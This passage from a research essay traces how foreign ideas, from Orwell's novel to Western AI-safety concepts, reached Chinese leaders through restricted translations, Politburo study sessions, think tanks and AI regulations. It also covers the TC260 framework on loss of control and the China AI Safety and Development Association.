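George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is by far the best documented of the three. In the 1970s Chen Shiwu, a deputy director of Xinhua, was editing a periodical of foreign translations and asked his colleague Dong Leshan for something long and unconventional that leaders might find useful. Dong, who had suffered in the Cultural Revolution, chose Orwell's novel. *Orwell in China* (Rank, 2013) quotes a friend's recollection that Dong had hesitated to propose the book because its parallels with recent Chinese history were so obvious. The periodical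 published it in three instalments between April and July 1979, in a print run of 5,000. The cover carried an instruction to look after copies carefully. An anonymous editor warned readers that Orwell had moved from the left to the extreme right, and that he distorted life under totalitarianism to stir up hatred of communism.

The first Chinese edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on the mainland appeared in 1979, though many accounts date it to 1985. In 1985 the Guangzhou publisher Huacheng issued the novel as a book, in a set with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*. This edition was also restricted, which library records can easily omit. For example, the University of Zurich's *Yi jiu ba si*, a database entry under the novel's Chinese title, lists the 1985 edition without noting that ordinary readers could not buy it. Huacheng published the novel openly in 1988.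 By 2012 Chinese publishers had brought out at least 13 translations, and Rank found one in a state-run shop near the North Korean border.

Rank is unsure why the party relaxed, but suggests that a foreign author and a London setting made the book easier to dismiss. Fu Weici, who translated Orwell's *Animal Farm*, said there was no problem as long as one equated the dystopia with the Soviet Union. The relaxation was uneven, and in 1997 Dong still had trouble publishing a volume that combined the two novels.

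These cases show that the party has had works hostile to communist rule translated for selected readers while keeping them from everyone else, sometimes for years. Hostile content therefore doesn't rule out an internal translation of a foreign essay on AI and dictatorship. Such translations also depend heavily on editors and translators. Orwell's novel was translated without senior leaders having to ask for it. An editor wanted something unusual, a translator with his own reasons picked the novel, and somebody added a preface that made it safe to print.

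### Whether the reading changed anything

Mao's own remarks are evidence that internal news reports have affected decisions. In 1959 he told provincial party secretaries that Internal Reference had frightened him by exaggerating the unrest at Beijing University in 1957. Schoenhals reads this as suggesting that the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which the party persecuted large numbers of intellectuals, was partly a result of this exaggeration. Mao warned the secretaries against simply trusting what they read. In 1962 he rebuked Xinhua for printing too many favourable reports on experiments that gave peasants more responsibility for their own farming, and banned further reports of this kind. Schoenhals thinks Mao feared the reports would win over his colleagues, though the evidence is scant.

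Both episodes involve domestic news, however. There is no comparable evidence for the foreign books, such as an official's testimony that Hayek or Djilas changed a decision. The reformers who introduced markets from the end of the 1970s had lived through a famine and two decades of planning, and could see that planning had gone badly without reading the 1962 edition of Hayek. Its editors also said they wanted readers to be better able to refute the book.

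The books had their clearest influence on people they were not intended for. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards raided homes and took over libraries, and many senior officials went to prison. The officials' restricted books passed to their children and other young people, who were out of school and had plenty of time. Some began to question what they had learned. The former worker on the grey and yellow books wrote in 1997 of having heard a good deal about their later influence.

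### Reports on AI

None of this scholarship identifies an internal report on AI risk or on a foreign government's AI strategy. Schoenhals wrote in 1985, and Zhao's interviewees described a system in which submissions, editing, circulation and leaders' comments are all classified. Even an author may learn little about what happened to a report. The lack of a published example is therefore weak evidence that no such reports exist.

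Officials have probably received some reports on American AI policy, since universities submit reports in great numbers and Chinese institutes follow that policy closely. One official told Zhao that his or her agency worked regularly with leading researchers in chemistry, biology and international relations, and the party has also been encouraging natural scientists to contribute. The number of reports is much weaker evidence that any of them covered AI-enabled lock-in, because an author would have to decide that the leadership wanted to hear about it.

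Outsiders could find evidence of a particular report even while its text stays secret. A university that counts officials' comments towards promotion has reason to record which reports received them, and a scholar may include a report's title in a list of achievements. Such a record would show that someone wrote about AI for officials and that an office or a leader took notice, but not what the report took from foreign writing. For that, outsiders would need the text, as they have for the Hayek preface and the 1979 notes on Orwell, both of which came to light long after they were written.

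The old translations are also an uncertain guide to the present. In 1962 an official who wanted to read Hayek in Chinese needed a publisher to translate and print his work. Machine translation may have reduced the party's need for restricted books, but its leaders still need someone to tell them which foreign arguments deserve their time.

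## What Politburo study sessions on AI show

Internal reports are secret, but the party usually announces when its top leaders have studied a subject together. At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures the members, and then Xi Jinping, the General Secretary, speaks. Xinhua publishes an official summary, called a readout, within a day or two, but the party does not publish the lecture. The party has announced two sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

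### How a session works

Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, set up the format shortly after he became General Secretary in 2002. He used it to consolidate his power and promote his own policies, according to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025. A session lasts about two hours, most of it taken up by the lecture. The General Secretary's priorities determine the subjects, which range widely. *二十届中央政治局集体学习* (2026), People's Daily Online's table of the current Politburo's sessions from October 2022 to April 2026, has 24 entries. They include World Trade Organization reform, the history of China's borderlands, religion and the discipline of officials, and only one is on AI.

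Study sessions have also become less frequent. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an annotated translation of the 2025 readout, puts the interval between sessions under Xi at roughly six weeks. The Chinese table lists nine sessions in 2023 and five in 2025.

Party staff choose the lecturer and help shape the text. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 said preparing had taken more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. An argument that officials dislike is therefore unlikely to reach the Politburo. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks the party picks lecturers to deliver what Xi expects, and increasingly picks them from inside the party-state. The table supports the second point. Politburo members gave the talks themselves in four of the 24 sessions. Only seven or eight of the 20 outside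 lecturers worked at universities, depending on whether one counts the director of an energy laboratory. Most of the others came from ministries, party departments, state academies or the army.

The lecturer also offers policy advice, which the readouts mention briefly but don't describe. The members discuss the lecture, and then Xi gives the speech that fills most of the readout. The ChinaTalk contributor believes that sessions usually settle and broadcast views the leader already holds, but Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls them important opportunities for the experts to inform senior leaders.

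Lower-level officials then have to show that they have taken notice. After the 2025 session, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces held special meetings on Xi's instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes this as *biaotai*, a public declaration of alignment. Zhejiang's party secretary promised a new computing system and faster adoption of AI. Policy documents also draw on some sessions. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, quoted a 2019 session.

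The same routine follows Xi's other speeches. On 17 July 2026 he gave a speech on AI governance at a conference in Shanghai, and on 29 July the party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, studied it as the first item on its agenda. The university's booklet reproducing the speech is marked "internal material", although Xi gave the speech to an international audience. Such study spreads approved wording efficiently but gives participants little reason to look up foreign sources.

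### The 2018 and 2025 sessions

The first session was on 31 October 2018, a year after China's national AI plan. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on the current state of AI and its trends. Xi presented AI chiefly as an opportunity in the passages quoted in *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. He compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because of its effect on other industries, and called it a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. The newspaper quotes loosely, changing "our country" to "the mainland", so its exact wording is unreliable.

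Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture on 25 April 2025. The title, "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, now included regulation. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks the obvious reason for the session was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had attracted worldwide attention that winter. If staff began work in January, a few months of preparation would put the session in April. The contributor also notes that each session came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough, the first after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the second after the release of ChatGPT, but admits this may be a coincidence.

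On self-reliance, both readouts express concern about China's weakness in basic research and core technology. In 2025 Xi was more specific, calling for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), which prints the Chinese and English side by side, includes a sentence in which Xi concedes "shortcomings and weaknesses" in these areas. CSET's translation omits that sentence, which makes Xi seem more confident.

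Applications had also become more prominent. In 2018 Xi spoke of research oriented towards needs and problems, while the 2025 headline included the word "application". The ChinaTalk contributor interprets this as a shift towards spreading existing technology through the economy.

The leadership asked in 2018 for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Xi repeated the phrase in 2025. The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", so the phrase applies equally to accidents, foreign attacks and threats to the party. Xi was much more concrete when he called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted officials to write laws, regulations and ethical rules faster, but he did not name any particular danger.

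International cooperation was a new theme at the 2025 session. Xi called AI a potential "international public good", offered to help poorer countries build their technical capacity, and asked for global rules and standards to be set early. The newsletter Sinocism read this as a reply to an American draft rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power.

### How much weight risk carried

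Specialists disagreed within days about the passage on risk. In *Forum* (2025), which Graham Webster edited for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, agreed that the leadership had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and found it unusual for such a document to devote a whole paragraph to safety. But they pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already contained similar mechanisms, and the standards agencies already had detailed workplans. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

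Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier party statements. The text doesn't mention large language models, AI agents or AGI, and Zheng specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the systems then attracting the most attention. Sinocism highlighted chips, faster adoption and the reply to Washington, but not risk.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each writer compared the text with. Singer compared it with Xi's earlier statements and found the language on risk stronger. Toner compared it with developments in AI since 2018 and with discussion in Silicon Valley, and found it old-fashioned. Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the text best, because risk takes up one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech, and most of the other five concern chips, industry, money, education and diplomacy.

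The Chinese wording is also slightly weaker than the English translations. Xi spoke of opportunities China has "never had before" and risks it has "never met before", but CSET, CSIS and Sinocism all translate both expressions as "unprecedented". The second could mean only that the risks are unfamiliar, not that they are greater than any before.

The missing subjects Toner points out are harder to interpret. She notes that Chinese regulators had been busy with generative AI, so officials clearly knew about it, and the leadership may not have wanted to feature it in public. The readout doesn't mention DeepSeek either, although DeepSeek was probably the reason for the session. The absence of AGI from the text is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it at the session.

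Analysts can therefore hold quite different views of what the leaders want. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks they expect to compete with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than racing to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks they would tacitly support AGI if it were useful and had basic safeguards. Triolo writes that they increasingly sense that the United States intends to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. That is close to the argument of some of the American essays, but Triolo doesn't explain how the leaders came to this view, and American export controls could have given them the same impression.

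### Looking for foreign texts behind the speech

The phrase "public good" is the best candidate for a foreign borrowing. Singer argues that Xi took it directly from international statements such as the one Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured to the Politburo three times on other subjects, was in the Venice group. He was also lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good".

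The ChinaTalk contributor finds the influence plausible but points to two differences. Xue and his colleagues meant that preventing AI disasters benefits everyone, while Xi meant that AI itself would. Xi also said "international", not "global", although Xinhua's English report blurred the distinction. "International" can describe a benefit that China shares with chosen partners. Xi had already used the phrase in his October 2022 report to the party congress, which called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, an international public good. The wording is therefore not distinctive enough to prove that he borrowed it. If he did, a Chinese professor is a more likely source than a foreign document.

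Costigan also traces talk of a "paradigm shift" in research. Foreign AI researchers have long used the phrase for leaps in what AI can do, and it appeared several times in a *People's Daily* article in March 2025. One use was close to the foreign meaning, while another referred to modernising old industries. A phrase can enter party language this way even if no leader has read the people who popularised it.

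Of the four American essays that Duff studied, only Aschenbrenner's, from June 2024, appeared well before the 2025 session. "Superintelligence Strategy" came out in March 2025 and "AI 2027" in early April, when Zheng's lecture was probably in rehearsal. Forethought's report on coups appeared in the same month as the session, and Amodei's essay is from 2026. Somebody could have added a late reference to one of the 2025 texts, but none of them is likely to have shaped the lecture.

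The lecturers' other work may indicate what the missing lectures covered. Zheng, who earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan, has called AI a double-edged sword, noting that technology has caused disasters before. He has also described giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's great challenges. Gao co-wrote a paper on security risks from artificial general intelligence and how to counter them. The ChinaTalk contributor infers that Xi's chosen experts take risk seriously, which may be right. But Gao's paper dates from 2021, so it cannot show what he told the Politburo three years earlier.

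A readout is good evidence of which subjects the leadership wanted officials to take seriously and which words it approved. It contains no citations, so showing that the leaders had read a particular Western essay would require other evidence, such as the text of a lecture or testimony from someone who helped prepare it. Lecturers sometimes talk about their involvement, as the 2013 professor did, though he described only the preparation.

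### Sessions since April 2025

The party announced no further Politburo session on AI between April 2025 and the end of July 2026. The closest was a session on "future industries", covered in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that warned against AI arms races in 2018. The State Council, which ranks below the Politburo, held a study session on AI in February 2026. Premier Li Qiang called for breakthroughs and wide use, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

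The public record also has gaps. The table has no 13th session, which must have taken place between March and May 2024. *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026), an article in 大纪元, a newspaper hostile to the party, points out that state media never reported the 26th session, held between late April and late July 2026. Its exact date and subject are unknown.

Two other sessions dealt more directly with staying in power. In November 2025 the Politburo studied the governance of online content. A year later *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, printed Xi's speech, which the United Daily News summarised in *習近平：過不了互聯網這一關 就過不了長期執政這一關* (2026). Xi told the Politburo that the party could not stay in power long-term unless it mastered the internet, and added that this was no exaggeration. He wanted rules for algorithms and labels on AI-generated content. He also said he had made the point about long-term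 rule many times before, so he did not need a recent foreign essay to see that controlling a technology could help the party keep power.

The other session, on 30 July 2026, was about defence. According to Xinhua's *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), Xi called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and a gradual move to an "intelligentised" military system. In a separate paragraph, the readout reports his demand that the army always obey the party. It contains no rule about whom an unmanned weapon should obey if its commander and the party disagree.

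## How think tanks and advisers carry foreign ideas into policy

Chinese regulations on AI are easier to trace to their sources than Chinese leaders' speeches. Regulators usually publish a draft before the final version, the wording is often distinctive, and some of the experts who help draft the rules talk about it afterwards. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has used this evidence to work out where two of the rules came from and how much of their content is foreign.

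### The policy funnel

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, events such as a new technology or business model create a need for rules. The release of ChatGPT, for example, prompted China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Xi Jinping's worldview and the party's ideology then determine what counts as a problem and which answers are unacceptable. The third layer is the "world of ideas", in which academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. Finally, party and government offices write the rules and bargain over them.

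Foreign ideas enter mainly through the layer of policymaking that Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", because the people in it follow foreign debates and officials ask them for help. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. His model is loose enough that it could fit almost any regulation, so its value depends on the histories he collected for it.

As far as Sheehan could tell in 2023, Xi had not managed the details of the AI rules. State media did not credit him with directing them, as it often does in other fields, and the rules were not as uncompromising as policies he had taken up personally, such as the COVID lockdowns. His call at the 2018 study session for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI gave officials a direction and left the rest to them. Debate about the rules was also unusually open, with far more room for experts than on a subject such as Taiwan, perhaps because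 the questions were technical and new and ministries had not yet built up interests to defend.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting. It was founded in 2014 and knows a great deal about controlling online content but less about AI. When its officials first discussed algorithms with the technology company ByteDance, the company's staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language. The CAC therefore consults many experts. More than a hundred may advise on a single regulation, and some draft parts of it.

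Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, breaks a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for earlier appearances of each in state newspapers, think tank reports, company publications and older rules. The method works best when a term is unusual enough to search for. It shows when an idea became public, but not who persuaded whom, because most drafting happens in private. Sheehan fills some of the gaps by talking to advisers, who may have reason to exaggerate their influence.

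### The rules on recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms decide what appears in a person's news feed, search results or shopping app. China's regulation on them took effect in March 2022. Sheehan searched state media for the Chinese term and found that criticism had grown from late 2016, much of it aimed at Toutiao, ByteDance's popular news app. That December the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to instil values in its users. The *People's Daily* soon replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks.

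The regulators did not need foreign writing to reach this point. Since 1949 the party had been able to hold somebody responsible for the stories featured in the news, but Toutiao let a program choose them. The resulting rules require companies to manually intervene in lists of trending topics so that the lists reflect "mainstream value orientations".

Advisers involved in drafting the regulation told Sheehan that it covers workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms because of a Chinese magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article spread rapidly and caused a public outcry. The Chinese sociologists on whom the magazine relied often cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who studied algorithms as a part of culture. Seaver's work gave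 them a way to describe what they had found in years of surveys among Chinese riders, but the demand for rest and fair pay did not come from him. The state took up only part of the riders' cause, and police went on detaining the leaders of their strikes.

The algorithm registry is the part of this regulation most likely to have been borrowed from abroad. Companies must file information with the CAC about any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the CAC publishes some of it. While the CAC was consulting on the regulation, one expert pointed to a New York City directory of the algorithms used by the city's agencies. Both lists briefly describe what an algorithm does and sometimes the data it uses.

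However, Sheehan is right to treat New York only as a possible inspiration. The Chinese government has long required people to register things as varied as construction projects and the colour of their cars. In 2016, the Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry after a student died following medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The expert's remark shows that somebody offered the drafters the foreign example, but they could easily have arrived at a registry without it.

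If they did borrow the idea, they reversed its purpose. New Yorkers can use their directory to see how their government makes decisions, whereas the Chinese registry covers private companies, and the CAC publishes little of what it collects. Sheehan finds this pattern throughout China's rules on data and AI, which give citizens real protection against companies but not against the party-state.

### Deepfakes and "deep synthesis"

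Foreign sources are more visible in the history of the rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The first article in Chinese state media to mention deepfakes, in August 2018, was about a project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to detect fake videos. Other early articles cited New York University research, American think tanks, and a video in which BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to say things he never said. Almost every early article that Sheehan found cited American research, and one cited a video by his own employer on how countries should tackle deepfakes.

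American material gave Chinese journalists a vocabulary and examples, but the pressure for rules came from incidents in China. In February 2019 an internet user put a well-known actress's face onto another actress in a clip from a 1994 television series. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned such use of a person's likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store and raised fears about privacy. In November the CAC issued rules requiring labels on fake audio and video.

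The most distinctive term in the final regulation, "deep synthesis", came from a Chinese company. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, argued in a report that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. The term had never appeared in state media before. The CAC put it in the title of the draft regulation in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how it got from Tencent's report to the draft, and suggests that Tencent's success may have worked against the company. Regulators had been concerned mainly with face-swapping, but the regulation also covered text and image editing, as Tencent's broader definition had.

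Tencent's report also summarised American and European proposals for laws on deepfakes, so the drafters could have learned of foreign options from a company that wanted light regulation. They wanted more foreign examples. Chinese analysts had hoped to study the debates over the European Union's AI Act, but the Act moved too slowly, and Sheehan reports that some of them saw going first as an added difficulty.

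In these cases, foreign work helped Chinese participants describe a problem and gave them a choice of remedies, but the central requirements of both regulations concerned control of online content, which the party had wanted all along. The cases therefore support a weaker claim than Sheehan's conclusion that Chinese openness to foreign ideas gives Americans a channel for influence.

### The institutions and the people

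In Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explains that Chinese experts close to the state commonly write about new technology in three steps. They study its features, assess its benefits and risks, and recommend what the government should do in light of its existing objectives. A foreign idea can easily enter the assessment, but in the recommendations it has to serve a goal the party already has.

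The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology but also works for the CAC. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance that CAICT leads in practice to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, and drafted technical requirements about two years before the regulations appeared. CAICT's reports for the industry often compare China with other countries. CAICT reports translated by CSET include a 2022 survey of AI in China and the world, and a 2021 paper, written with the research arm of the retailer JD, that recommended caution in research on artificial general intelligence. The alliance still brings CAICT and government officials together. CAICT's president and a senior official from the ministry attended its plenary meeting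 in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies how other countries regulate algorithms and makes recommendations for China. Its dean, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, so he can bring a foreign proposal to officials under his own name. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* in which Chinese and Western researchers warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

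Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the institute's honorary chair. She also runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds long-running unofficial talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution. She is best placed to reach the foreign policy establishment. Andrew Yao has more standing with scientists and with Xi, who sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings that produced the Venice statement. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council. He also signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear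 war.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the laboratory's safety tests. One of them, SALAD-Bench, checks whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or manipulate people. The laboratory supplies officials with tests more than with policy arguments, though its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI.

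Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, does not report to a ministry, so its influence depends on bringing people together and working with bodies that do. In March 2024, it and CAICT asked companies for examples of good practice in managing the risks of the most advanced models. One of its staff also helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after a 2023 summit.

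The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) works mainly on foreign affairs and security, and foreign scholars generally link it to the Ministry of State Security. It plays no part in Sheehan's account of either regulation. That is weak evidence that it lacked influence, because Sheehan relies on public drafts and on advisers who are willing to talk, and an institute that writes for security officials would have fewer of both.

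The whole list has the same bias. Foreign researchers know most about Chinese experts who speak English, attend international meetings and answer questions, and they tend to study those who share their concerns. Singer, Elmgren and Guest interviewed dozens of people for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They admire Yao, Xue and their colleagues but describe them as a minority in policy circles concerned mainly with development and competitiveness.

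### The 2017 plan and the American reports of 2016

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a strategic plan for American AI research. Nine months later the State Council issued China's national AI plan. The timing makes borrowing look plausible, and the drafters knew that other governments had strategies, because the Chinese plan mentions them. Both governments wanted long-term research, more trained people, technical standards, and work on ethics and safety.

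But almost any national AI strategy would contain those items, and the texts share no borrowed phrase as distinctive as "deep synthesis". The Chinese plan's technical priorities, such as "crowd intelligence" and "hybrid-augmented intelligence", match a programme called AI 2.0 that Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published in December 2016. The government's 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, had already presented AI as the next engine of growth (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, 2025). In the same year, Washington stopped Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories, which gave Beijing its own reason to plan for self-reliance.

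Some of the Chinese plan has no counterpart in the American reports. The plan set targets for the size of the AI industry, rising to a trillion yuan by 2030, and suggested that AI could help officials maintain social stability by following changes in the public's thinking and psychology.

The American reports probably affected the plan's urgency more than its content. They showed that a rival government was organising itself, although AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol seven months earlier had already made the same point more vividly. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call Chinese AI policies of this period a wish list. From 2019 the policies became narrower and more cautious as officials responded to particular problems such as deepfakes.

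### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is the foreign concern most likely to interest the Communist Party, because the Party values control. It now appears in several official Chinese documents. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to risks and countermeasures from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC.

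TC260 released the first version of the AI safety governance framework on 9 September 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), it was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced the year before. Elmgren and Guest note that it covered bias, misinformation and cyberattacks, as well as the risk that AI could escape human control or make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

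The second version, from September 2025, is more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it. An appendix of principles begins with loss of control and calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt a system at once. They also warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about weapons, and recommend that developers leave sensitive weapons information out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the update had brought existential risks into policy.

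Part of this looks home-grown. Xi asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, Fu Ying's group adopted a similar principle in 2019, and Xue's committee wrote in its 2021 norms that AI should always remain under human control, two years before extinction from AI became a common subject in Western politics. Foreign influence is still possible, because a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, when Western researchers were already writing about them.

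Elmgren and Guest found that a 2024 CAICT report on its safety tests prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton's fears that machines could take over from humanity. Hinton is a British-Canadian pioneer of AI. The tests apparently look for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. This is one of the few cases in which a Chinese state body cited a foreign thinker on AI risk and also built tests that seem to address his concern. But the tests might reflect ordinary censorship, because a chatbot that demands rights would worry a Chinese regulator even without any fear of an AI takeover.

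The weapons passage in the Chinese framework suggests that its drafters adapted a Western category instead of simply copying it. Western safety researchers usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. By 2025 it was also harder to separate foreign ideas from Chinese ones, because Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed or helped to write several of the international texts from which Chinese officials might have borrowed.

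The framework's emphasis also differs from that of Western safety writing. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because the party would then lose control of it too. The binding rules still focus mainly on political content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect this to change.

TC260 also wrote a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI. Elmgren and Guest report that an early draft mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, it left these risks out of the first draft. This is a single example, but it suggests that such language is easier to keep in voluntary guidance than in texts that companies have to follow.

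The framework could still lead to binding rules. It resembles the voluntary AI framework published by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into requirements much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Although the framework has an official English translation, Sheehan and Singer also consider it sincere, because the CAC launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later.

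In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). These figures don't show whether any of the proposed standards deals with loss of control.

In his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws and monitoring to keep AI "always under human control". In English, the second phrase repeats the wording of the 2021 norms, which suggests that the immediate source was a Chinese document. The passage appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The compilation collects encouraging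 statements and leaves out discouraging ones, but it is still good evidence that the term "loss of control" has reached the top of the party.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest case of China taking up a foreign idea. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. China attended the summit but had no such body. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk in the United States, prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would like one.

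A month later the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The committee's text didn't mention an institute or define the risks, but some people took it as encouragement. Over the following months, Singer and colleagues report, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. The government did not choose among them. CnAISDA, which opened in Paris in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit, is a network that includes Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute at the Academy of Sciences.

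CnAISDA's founders acknowledged the foreign model. They described the organisation as China's version of an AI safety institute, and in their launch document they referred to other countries' institutes and their work on evaluation, research and standards. Those are largely the functions the British institute announced for itself in 2023.

CnAISDA's founders adopted the name and diplomatic role of the foreign institutes but did not set up a laboratory. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, so China could follow a foreign precedent for this structure too. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but it cannot require companies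 to submit them.

China's wish to take part in international discussions of AI safety explains much of this. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the other countries at first left China out of their network of institutes, and that CnAISDA was a bid to be included. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed it mainly to take part, while the scientists involved seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. The scientists may have succeeded because their project also gave the government something it wanted.

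CnAISDA's founders adjusted the message for each audience. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. In the English version of its launch document, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence. In the Chinese version it calls only for early warning of such systems, which does not commit anyone to setting a threshold. The English version also proposes joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese mentions only the making and spreading of false information.

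Fu Ying also used the launch to disagree with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded in the *South China Morning Post* that such models are easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so accepting Bengio's view would have hurt China's interests.

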